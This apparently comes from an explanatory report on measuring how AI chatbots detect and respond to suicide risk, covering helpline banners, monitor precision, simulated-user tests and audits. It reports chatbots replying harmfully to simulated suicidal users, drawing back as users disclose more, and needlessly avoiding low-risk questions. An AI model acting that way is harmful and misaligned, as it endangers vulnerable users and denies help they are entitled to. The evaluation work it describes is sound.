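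People have practical reasons to resist a referral too. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues avoids the 988 line because she fears a police visit. A professional in the same study thought simply giving out a crisis number could feel to users as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another said a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later decided it had been right. He thinks the advice was easier to accept because he lives ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

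A main model can also make people feel dismissed without a banner or refusal. In a study at the IASEAI 2026 conference on AI safety and ethics, Judd and colleagues found that only 14% of OLMo-2-32b's 829 replies to clients played by clinicians invited further talk about the risk. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if the disclosure came in the first message and 0.8% if it came in the seventh, after six other risk factors.

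In the first message, the model acknowledged the risk an estimated 85% of the time for past self-injury but only 27% for past suicidal thoughts. It acknowledged risk more often as the disclosures accumulated, so a test that tracked only acknowledgement would have shown it improving while it was withdrawing from the conversation.

Judd and colleagues consider this withdrawal a hazard in itself. Many people confide in a chatbot because they expect others to judge them. If its replies become distant just as they disclose more, they may feel rejected again and stop looking for help. Earlier research links such stigma to hiding an illness, deeper depression and poorer adherence to treatment. By contrast, talking directly about suicide seems to protect people in clinical settings.

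The argument is plausible, but the study measured replies, not their effect on people at risk. The clinicians wrote the clients' messages and rated the replies themselves, and they used five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors. A company could easily run the same check on its own chatbot by counting how often replies to flagged messages invite the user to continue. It could then see whether users who are invited to continue are more likely to stay or accept help.

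### Complaints about switched models

Users complain when a company changes the model they talk to. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new chatbot models, paraphrases one user who was angry that ChatGPT ignored the model they had picked and then lectured them. Another complained that safety updates were "blocking conversations I've had safely for months". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects Japanese and English reactions to the sudden move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. One Japanese user wrote, "I cried all morning," and compared the old model to a friend.

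Such posts show how strongly some people feel, but not how many people feel that way, because those who noticed no difference had little reason to post. Much of the grief was also about losing a model altogether, which is different from having one message answered by another model.

Tests of the models suggest that users may be noticing a real change but misnaming it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies by GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. Users had called the newer models cold, but the measured difference was in how the models approached safety, such as how early they detected a crisis and how cautiously they gave advice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 on scenarios in which users had signalled that they didn't want solutions. GPT-5 recognised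 their distress almost as well as GPT-4.1, but more often went straight to a bullet-pointed plan.

A user who is switched to such a model in the middle of a painful conversation might well call it cold, even if its first sentence is kind. In an acute crisis, though, a concrete next step may be what the person needs. To measure how a switch affects users, a company could randomly leave some borderline messages with the default model, provided both models handle risk acceptably. It could compare how many users in each group complain, switch back or abandon the conversation.

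### Going quiet or going elsewhere

A psychologist in Tang and colleagues' study said that when she has to escalate clients' suicidal intent, they often feel she has broken their trust and say they won't tell her anything next time. She can try to repair the relationship over later sessions, but she doubted that an AI could do the same.

This kind of silence, like that of users who fear an alert, is hard to see in a company's own figures. Suppose 100 flagged users mention suicidal thoughts in March and only 60 of them do in April. The other 40 may have recovered, or they may have learned what sets off the banner. Comparing users just above and below the threshold would help, since both groups should recover at about the same rate. The company could also use an anonymous survey to ask users whether there is anything they no longer tell the chatbot.

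Others leave, like the woman who had asked about prayer. She moved from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which she found less deep but more willing to guide her. Her case doesn't show that people at risk of suicide tend to move to less careful products, and Gemini has its own safeguards. Measuring how often this happens would require a survey that follows people across several chatbots. If many of those who leave are at risk, a company could make its own product look safer while putting those users in more danger.

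A safeguard can lower user satisfaction and still be right. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who commented on Trusted Contact, told the psychiatrist Frances in an interview (*Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, 2025) that some suicidal people share prompts telling a chatbot never to refer them to professionals. They would presumably give high ratings to a chatbot that obeyed. Whiteside wants chatbots to push harder for human contact as distress rises. She argues that suicidal thinking narrows attention to a single way out, and that the worst of it often passes within days or even hours. If she is right, a safeguard that delays someone could save their life even if it annoys them.

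### Helpline notices that people skip

Search engines have shown helpline notices for longer than chatbots have, and their logs cover far more people. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in four places. Of the people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, Google showed notices while Bing did not, but users of both were about equally likely to make another suicide-related search.

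Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices aren't associated with harm and that any benefit to later searches is small. Their data don't include phone calls, so they don't show whether anyone dialled the number in a notice.

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) did count calls. It reports on an ad for the US suicide hotline that ran for 16 days in 2019. Google showed the ad 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times (4.0%), and 101 of those clicks led to a call. Google's own hotline banner may have been on many of the same pages, in which case these callers had skipped it. The paper mentions "banner blindness", the tendency to ignore anything on a page that looks like a banner.

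A second campaign, in Australia, shows why clicks alone are a poor measure. The ads led to a website with survivors' stories, calming activities and support services. The team counted a visit as engaged if the person stayed for more than two minutes or did something useful, such as opening the list of services.

| Type of search | Clicked on the ad | Engaged after clicking | Engaged, as a share of all showings |
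|---|---|---|---|
| General distress, such as loneliness | 5.1% | 21.9% | 1.1% |
| Explicit suicidal thoughts | 3.5% | 31.4% | 1.1% |
| Looking for help | 6.3% | 29.7% | 1.9% |

People whose searches explicitly mentioned suicidal thoughts clicked least often, but those who did click were more likely to engage than people with general distress. Per showing, the ad worked equally well for both groups. *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* also reports the weakest response from searches about suicidal thoughts. A company that adjusted its banner to maximise total clicks might therefore end up with one that suits mildly unhappy users but is less helpful to those in most danger.

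None of these search studies measured how people respond when they see a notice for the tenth time. Chatbot companies could measure this quite easily, because they can count how often each account has seen the banner. If the click rate falls from 4% at the first showing to almost nothing at the fifth, the later banners are adding friction with little benefit. The company could then show them less often or change what they offer.

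### When extra friction helps

Koko, which makes the safety plan that Claude's banner links to, provides the best evidence that an added step can be worth the interruption. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a trial on Koko's peer-support app, where users post about their problems and other users reply. In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. A classifier screened their posts, and three human moderators checked its lower-confidence flags. This process identified 1,580 users as possibly in crisis, who became the trial's participants.

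All users saw a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on as usual. The app asked the others how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". Those who gave another answer got a menu of common objections, each with a short reply. The most popular objections were "I just want to chat" (53.1%) and not wanting the police called (42.5%). Users who chose the objection about the police could read that fewer than 1% of calls to crisis lines lead to an emergency visit.

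Five hours later, the app sent a follow-up survey asking users whether they had used any of the services. Half of those who answered started the survey within about 11 hours of seeing the list.

| | Services list only | With the added exchange |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Used a crisis service, of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Used a crisis service, if everyone who didn't answer is counted as not using one | 16.1% | 20.5% |

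Among those who answered, the exchange led one more person to use a crisis service for every 11 who were offered it. If nobody who didn't answer used a service, the figure was one more for every 23. Either result is good for a few automated messages and far better than the ads' rate of about six calls for every 1,000 times they were shown, though Koko's users had already posted about a crisis on a support app.

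The extra questions also did not appear to put users off. About three-quarters of those who answered rated Koko's bot as good, with no clear difference between the groups, and the two groups were about equally likely to answer the follow-up (42% and 41%).

The result still needs to be replicated on a chatbot. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, and their use of services was self-reported. The control group was never asked how likely they were to use the services, so the question itself may have had an effect, separate from that of the replies to objections. Morris co-founded Koko and had an interest in the outcome. The trial also didn't test whether the exchange reduced suicide attempts.

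About a third of the flagged people told the app that they weren't in crisis themselves. Roughly half of these said it had misread their post, and the others said they had written about someone else. Yet of those who claimed a misreading and later answered the follow-up, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service, so some had probably denied a real crisis. A chatbot company that counted every click on "this doesn't apply to me" as a false positive would underestimate its monitor's precision. Retraining the monitor on those clicks would also train it to miss people who play down their distress.

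### The cost of a mistaken question

When the monitor's result is uncertain, the main model could ask the user directly about suicide. Many people worry that asking could give someone the idea, which would make a false alarm dangerous as well as annoying.

Research reviews don't support the fear that asking people about suicide harms them. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, pooled 18 studies and found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, after people were exposed to questions or other content about suicide. Some of that drop may be distress fading on its own. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) found no significant harm across 13 articles. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who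 weren't, and also found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They want more high-quality trials before treating the question as settled. The three reviews probably share many of the same studies, so their findings aren't independent.

A chatbot might ask about suicide repeatedly, and the evidence on repeated questions is slightly less reassuring. It comes from studies that send questions to people's phones, often several times a day. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* reports no overall worsening, but a few patients reacted badly. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* cites a 14-day comparison in which including questions about suicide made no difference to suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm.

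Some of the high-risk people interviewed for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* said the repeated questions had intensified or even triggered their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it had led to planning or suicidal behaviour. The participants had been told to stop if the questions became too much. A chatbot that asks repeatedly should also let users stop the questions.

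Asking users directly about suicide also gives the monitor better information. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a model that judged people's need for support from what they wrote became more accurate when an explicit question about suicidality was added, partly because people often don't raise the subject themselves.

So a single mistaken question probably does little psychological harm, and the threshold for asking it can be much lower than the threshold for alerting a relative. The novelist may still find it irritating, since she had only asked for help with chapter nine and, unlike the people in these studies, hadn't agreed to take part in research.

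### A random experiment with two banners

A company can compare two banner designs without denying anyone a helpline. Suppose banner A is a single line below the reply, and banner B covers the reply until the user closes it. The company randomly assigns each user to one design and keeps them on it, so that it can also measure the effects of seeing the banner repeatedly and how often users return. After 10,000 flagged users have seen each banner, clinicians judge who was at risk without knowing which banner each person saw. They find 1,000 people at risk in each group, so the monitor's precision is 10%. All the figures are invented.

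| | Banner A | Banner B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users who open the helpline page | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| At-risk users who don't (missed) | 970 | 940 |
| Safe users who abandon the conversation | 360 of 9,000 (4%) | 810 of 9,000 (9%) |

Some of the safe users would have left anyway, but random assignment should make that number about the same in both groups. B therefore reaches 30 more people at risk and drives away 450 more safe users, or 15 for each extra person reached. Let W be the number of abandoned conversations that the company considers as bad as one missed person. The total harm from each banner is the number of abandoned conversations plus W times the number of people it misses.

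| W | Cost of banner A | Cost of banner B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,210 | 5,510 | A |
| 15 | 14,910 | 14,910 | Equal |
| 100 | 97,360 | 94,810 | B |

Most people would probably set W well above 15, since an abandoned chat about a novel is a small loss. The break-even value of W depends heavily on the monitor's precision. At a precision of 1%, 100 of the 10,000 flagged users are at risk. B reaches 3 more of them than A does and drives away 495 more safe users, so B is the better choice only if W exceeds 165. If W is 100, the company should choose B with the more precise monitor and A with the less precise one.

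The measured gain from B is also subject to chance. With 1,000 at-risk users in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 48 people, which puts the break-even value of W between about 9 and 38 at 10% precision. A company that sets W at 100 can choose B with some confidence, but one that sets it at 20 needs a larger experiment.

The calculation also leaves out at-risk users who abandon the conversation. Suppose 50 of them leave without opening the helpline page under A, and 80 do under B. If losing one of these users does as much additional harm as missing one, the 30 extra departures cancel out the 30 extra people reached. B then has no net benefit for at-risk users and still drives away the 450 safe users, so A is better whatever the value of W. The company therefore has to record abandonment separately for at-risk users, and follow up with some of those who left to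 find out whether they got help elsewhere.

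## Testing the system before launch and auditing it afterwards

Before launch, developers can test a monitor on labelled messages and then in conversations with simulated users. The first test is quick to rerun whenever the model, its instructions or the threshold changes, and the second shows how the monitor and the main model work together over a whole conversation. But only real conversations show how users word their distress and how often the system misses it.

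### Labelled messages and hidden weak spots

A monitor can have a good average score and still miss every case of a certain kind. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 150 artificial conversations based on labelled posts. RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, identified the type of concern most accurately (76.7%) but missed every suicide attempt and every severe case. GPT-4o scored only 32.0% but caught every severe case and half of the attempts.

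RoBERTa could score well because more than half of the conversations had nothing to do with suicide. The test seems to have included only eight severe cases, but a model that misses all eight very probably catches fewer than a third of such cases in general.

A monitor that flags everyone and one that flags nobody can get nearly the same F1 score when it is averaged over the at-risk and safe categories, even though the first catches every person at risk and the second catches none. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), some models labelled every call as at risk. Since 52% of the calls were, these models had an average F1 of 0.34. Labelling every call as safe would have given 0.32.

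Test results also depend on the type of crisis. Nelson and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on Verily's 900 artificial crisis messages, most of which concerned dangers other than suicide or self-harm. The tool caught 41.9% of them overall, but its sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 91.6% across categories, partly because OpenAI didn't design it for all of them. It caught 88.2% of messages about suicide and self-harm written by people. A company that wants to detect suicide risk would learn little from the overall figure. If it also wants to detect psychosis or neglect, the 88.2% could badly mislead it.

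### Languages and age groups

Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models on posts in six languages. Four of their datasets, all from X, concerned suicidal ideation. The table shows F1 scores for three of the models when given instructions but no examples.

| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
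| Thai | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Arabic | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Each language has its own dataset, so the table doesn't show that Spanish is harder than Portuguese. It is fairer to compare models within the same language, and the small models do far worse in those comparisons. This matters because many monitors are small models. However, all three models are now old, and fine-tuning generally improved the small ones.

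The evidence for translating messages into English first is mixed. After Raihan and colleagues translated the posts into English and back, GPT-4o's F1 score fell by 0.07 in all four languages when it reasoned in writing before answering. The Arabic helpline study found that translation into English can preserve performance, but it tested this only on its own set of calls. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English with Chinese, warns that the language alone can change screening outcomes, and recommends audits in several languages.

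To test for bias between groups, researchers can change only the description of a message's author. *HALF* (2025) uses a language model to remove clues about gender, nationality and age from posts, then adds every combination of gender, ethnicity and age group, producing 18 versions of each post. If a monitor flags the version attributed to a young woman but not the one attributed to an old man, the description must be the reason. The method can't show whether the monitor detects despair in the way older men actually write about it, because the 18 versions differ only in the description.

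Many tests leave out teenagers. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a large evaluation of how chatbots handle crises, covers only English-language messages from adults. A company whose product is open to 14-year-olds can't assume its results apply to those users.

Splitting a test set into groups also makes the results for each group less certain, because each has fewer examples. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 risky messages in Tamil, its true sensitivity in that language could be from 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. A company with five languages, three age groups and four types of risk has 60 combinations, and would need 12,000 risky messages to test each with 200. Few companies could pay clinicians to label that many, so it makes sense to start with the largest groups of users and those whose risky messages the monitor is most likely to miss.

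Published tests become less useful as models improve. Stamatis and colleagues ran four of them on Ash's main model and several general-purpose models. All the models scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so those tests are no longer useful for comparing them. Another test had 30 questions about suicide, graded by how risky they were to answer. Ash directly answered the least risky questions only about 5% of the time, while three GPT-5-generation models always did. This could be sensible caution or needless avoidance, and a company that counted only harmful answers wouldn't notice it.

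### How VERA-MH works

Simulated users, unlike labelled messages, can react to what the chatbot says. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses simulated users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared VERA-MH's ratings with those of clinicians.

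Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, or personas, which differ in age, background, symptoms, level of suicide risk and how openly the person talks about it. Language models played these personas in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, each up to 20 turns long. Another language model, the judge, then rated each conversation on five points:

- whether the chatbot noticed possible risk
- whether it asked about it clearly
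- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive without reinforcing suicidal thinking
- whether it respected the limits of an AI.

For each point, the rubric describes best practice, behaviour that is poor but unlikely to cause harm, and behaviour with a high potential for harm. The worst behaviour decides the rating, so a chatbot that gives a crisis number in one message and discourages the user from seeking human help in another gets the lowest rating for guidance. A chatbot that detects risk where there is none gets the middle rating.

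Three clinicians rated each conversation with the same rubric. The judge model's agreement with their majority view, corrected for chance, was 0.81 for GPT-4o and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 across four judge models. This was about the same as the clinicians' agreement with one another, which was 0.77.

The judge was less reliable on the most important ratings. Depending on the model, it flagged only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful, so a company that relied on it alone would miss roughly one in five of these failures. Running the judge again wouldn't help much, because each model gave nearly the same ratings every time and would mostly repeat its errors.

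Agreement also varied with the chatbot being tested. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement was 0.92 on GPT-4o's own conversations but 0.71 on Gemini 3's. The groups were small, and a model may be better at judging text in its own style. Still, a company that replaces its main model should have clinicians check the judge again on the new model's replies.

All the authors worked for Spring Health and held shares in its parent company. The clinicians also worked there, so they may have agreed with each other more than a mixed group would. The test is still useful for finding specific weaknesses. In half of the 90 conversations, for example, the judge gave the chatbot the worst rating for failing to find out whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

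### Teenagers who decline help

VERA-MH's first version has no personas under 18. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without special instructions, and 24.9% when their instructions gave the user's age and told them to put safety first and avoid encouraging emotional dependence.

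The instructions reduced failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but helped much less with suicide risk. The chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where these came up, and the failure rate for self-harm stayed close to 75%. The team tested the models through developer interfaces, without the banners and monitors of a finished product. A monitor could help most in these cases, if it recognises indirect signs better than the main model does.

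Other tests could copy SAFE-Teen's method of duplicating the conversation when a chatbot offers help. The simulated teenager accepts in one copy and declines in the other, so any consistent difference afterwards comes from that choice. Declining outside help increased failures involving emotional dependence for more than 90% of the chatbots. A test in which every simulated user accepts help would have missed this increase.

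### Companion apps and general chatbots

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) used simulated users to compare companion apps, which offer friendship or role-play, with general-purpose chatbots. It tested the finished products through their public interfaces. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

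The team created six personas, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each persona had two versions, one with passive thoughts of suicide (the ideation stage) and one with an explicit plan (the planning stage). The team ran ten conversations for every combination of persona, stage and chatbot, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 turns each. They then used GPT-5.4 to check the chatbots' replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five instances of such behaviour.

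| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The products differed more at the planning stage than at ideation. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% at ideation to 10.0% at planning, perhaps because it responds more carefully to an explicit plan. Grok's rate rose from 65% to 100%, and Replika's average number of harmful instances per conversation rose from 6 to 18. The companion apps referred users to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations at ideation and 17.9% at planning, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the general chatbots.

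Recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe response. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, and it behaved harmfully at least five times in about the same share. It would have scored well on a test that measured only risk detection. In one conversation with a Character.AI character, a content filter did not interrupt until the eighteenth turn, long after the user had started describing a plan, and the conversation then continued.

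The nine behaviours range in seriousness from giving instructions for suicide to minimising a problem or drawing the user away from other people. Most of GPT-5.5's instances at the ideation stage were of this last kind. A conversation with five such instances is worrying, but less serious than one in which the chatbot encourages suicide.

Claude Sonnet 5's rate of full recognition fell from 100% at ideation to 76.7% at planning, but the scoring was stricter at the planning stage. A conversation couldn't count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed a single message about planning or acting.

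Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but they didn't check GPT-5.4's labels against their own. Those labels may have been too harsh or too lenient, and GPT-5.4 may also have scored GPT-5.5 too generously, since OpenAI makes both. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as 10% to 92.5%, but the order of chatbots with similar scores is much less certain.

### Why simulated users can mislead

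Simulated users often don't behave as instructed. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians' ratings of how openly a simulated user talked about risk matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. This mismatch matters because a monitor is most likely to fail with people who reveal little. The clinicians found the simulated users' communication style only "somewhat realistic", and some said the users repeated themselves. Stamatis and colleagues cite research in which simulated users were too agreeable. A real person might change the subject, make a joke or stop replying for two days.

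A large number of conversations can also make a test look more precise than it is. In Singapore's comparison, each chatbot had 120 conversations, but these came from only six personas at two stages, with ten repeats of each. Repeating the conversation with the one widow persona shows how much a chatbot's replies vary, but not how it would treat other widows. At the planning stage, the companion apps averaged 29.2 harmful instances with the widow and 8.9 with a 26-year-old woman. With only one persona per group, the comparison can't show whether age, bereavement or some other detail caused the difference.

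Simulations also can't measure precision in live use, because nearly all the simulated users are at risk. Developers could add thousands who want help with spreadsheets or song lyrics, but they would still have to guess how common each type of conversation is.

### The Ash audit

Stamatis and colleagues carried out one of the largest published audits of real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. The team randomly sampled 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A judge model checked every session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury and flagged 800.

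Ash's monitor had already flagged 456 of those 800. The team sent only the other 344 to clinicians, who confirmed the 80 cases the monitor had missed. The main model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The remaining three concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation as the session ended. In another, the user promised to contact someone, but Ash gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning any resources. The team counted all three as failures, even though two of the users received crisis resources in other sessions.

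The two layers compensated for each other's errors. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800 sessions, or 0.38%, but this figure is hard to interpret because many of those sessions showed no real risk. Of the 80 confirmed cases that the monitor missed, 3 (3.75%) received no crisis resources.

The audit is less informative about the monitor itself. Clinicians didn't review the 456 sessions it had flagged, so nobody knows how many were false alarms. Assuming none were, the monitor caught 456 of the 536 risky sessions among those the judge flagged, so its detection rate for that group was at most 85%.

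A separate random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions suggests that the monitor's sensitivity may be lower. Clinicians read these sessions without knowing how the judge or the monitor had classified them. They found six risky sessions, or 1%, which would mean about 200 in the whole set. If the monitor missed at least 80 of 200, it caught no more than 60%. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, and that upper limit could be about 80%. Either way, Ash depends heavily on its main model to detect what the monitor misses.

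The judge flagged all six risky sessions in this sample and five safe ones, so its precision was 54.5%. That is good enough for choosing which sessions clinicians should read.

### What zero failures can prove

Ash gave crisis resources in all six risky sessions, so the random sample contained no complete failures. The rule of three shows how much this proves. If each conversation has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is:

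(1 − p)^n

If a proportion p of all conversations fail, there is some chance that a random sample of n conversations will contain no failures. The highest plausible value of p is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that value is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in 600 conversations, so they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations fail.

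That sounds reassuring, but 99% of the sample couldn't have failed in this way because the users weren't at risk. If 1% of conversations are risky, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that the system fails half of the people who need help. For them, the relevant sample size is six. The shortcut isn't accurate for such a small number, so the full formula is needed:

1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

A system with zero failures in six risky conversations could therefore still have a true failure rate of almost 40%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a company would need about 60 risky conversations without a failure. At Ash's base rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 random sessions to find them. If one in 2,000 messages is risky, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, they would have to read about 120,000 messages.

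The Ash team's combination of a judge model and a smaller random sample is cheaper, but it would be stronger if clinicians also reviewed some of the sessions the monitor flagged. The team could then estimate the monitor's precision and get a better estimate of its sensitivity.

Clinicians also need to see enough of the conversation to understand indirect language. One Ash user's private code for self-harm, for example, makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier messages. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese group chats about suicide on Telegram and found that 37.6% of the high-risk samples contained only indirect signals, such as slang or abbreviations. Removing the surrounding messages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average F1 score only from 0.76 to 0.73. But the study had left out conversations on which its labelling models disagreed, and context may matter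 most in those.

Users who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, who could have more to hide or trust the company less. Audits also go out of date: Ash's audit covers two months of 2025, and a new model, threshold or slang term could change the results.

### What the law asks companies to document

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. As Krishnan and colleagues explain, operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and refer users who express it to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, they must also send the state an annual report that includes the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year.

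New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, but it doesn't require a yearly count. Neither state sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false positive rate, so a company could comply with a monitor that misses many people at risk. Krishnan and colleagues note that similar rules are emerging elsewhere.

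Anthropic has published a protocol of this kind for Claude. It describes how automated systems look for signs of risk, which helplines the banner offers and how the company handles concerns reported by users or other people. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, but it gives no figures for sensitivity, false alarms or precision, so readers can't tell how often the systems flag the right people.

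A yearly count of referrals wouldn't fill this gap. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users at risk and report the same number of referrals, with at most one per user.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to users at risk | 900 | 100 |
| Referrals to other users | 9,100 | 9,900 |
| Total reported to the state | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose company A reaches 90% of the people at risk and company B reaches only 10%, but their reports look identical. A rising count in these reports could mean that more users are in distress, that the company has lowered its threshold, or that it is raising more false alarms.

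Companies count referrals differently. Anthropic's banner also covers fiction and people asking how to help a friend, but the two-hour gap between showings limits how often it appears. A company that displayed a banner after every flag would report more referrals for the same conversations.

The count is more useful for tracking one product over time. If referrals fall by a third in the week after a company changes its model, someone should find out why. To compare companies, a regulator could ask for a small audit alongside the total. If clinicians read 500 randomly chosen referrals from each company in the example, they would find about 45 real cases at company A and about 5 at company B. They would also have to read conversations the monitor didn't flag, to find the people it missed.
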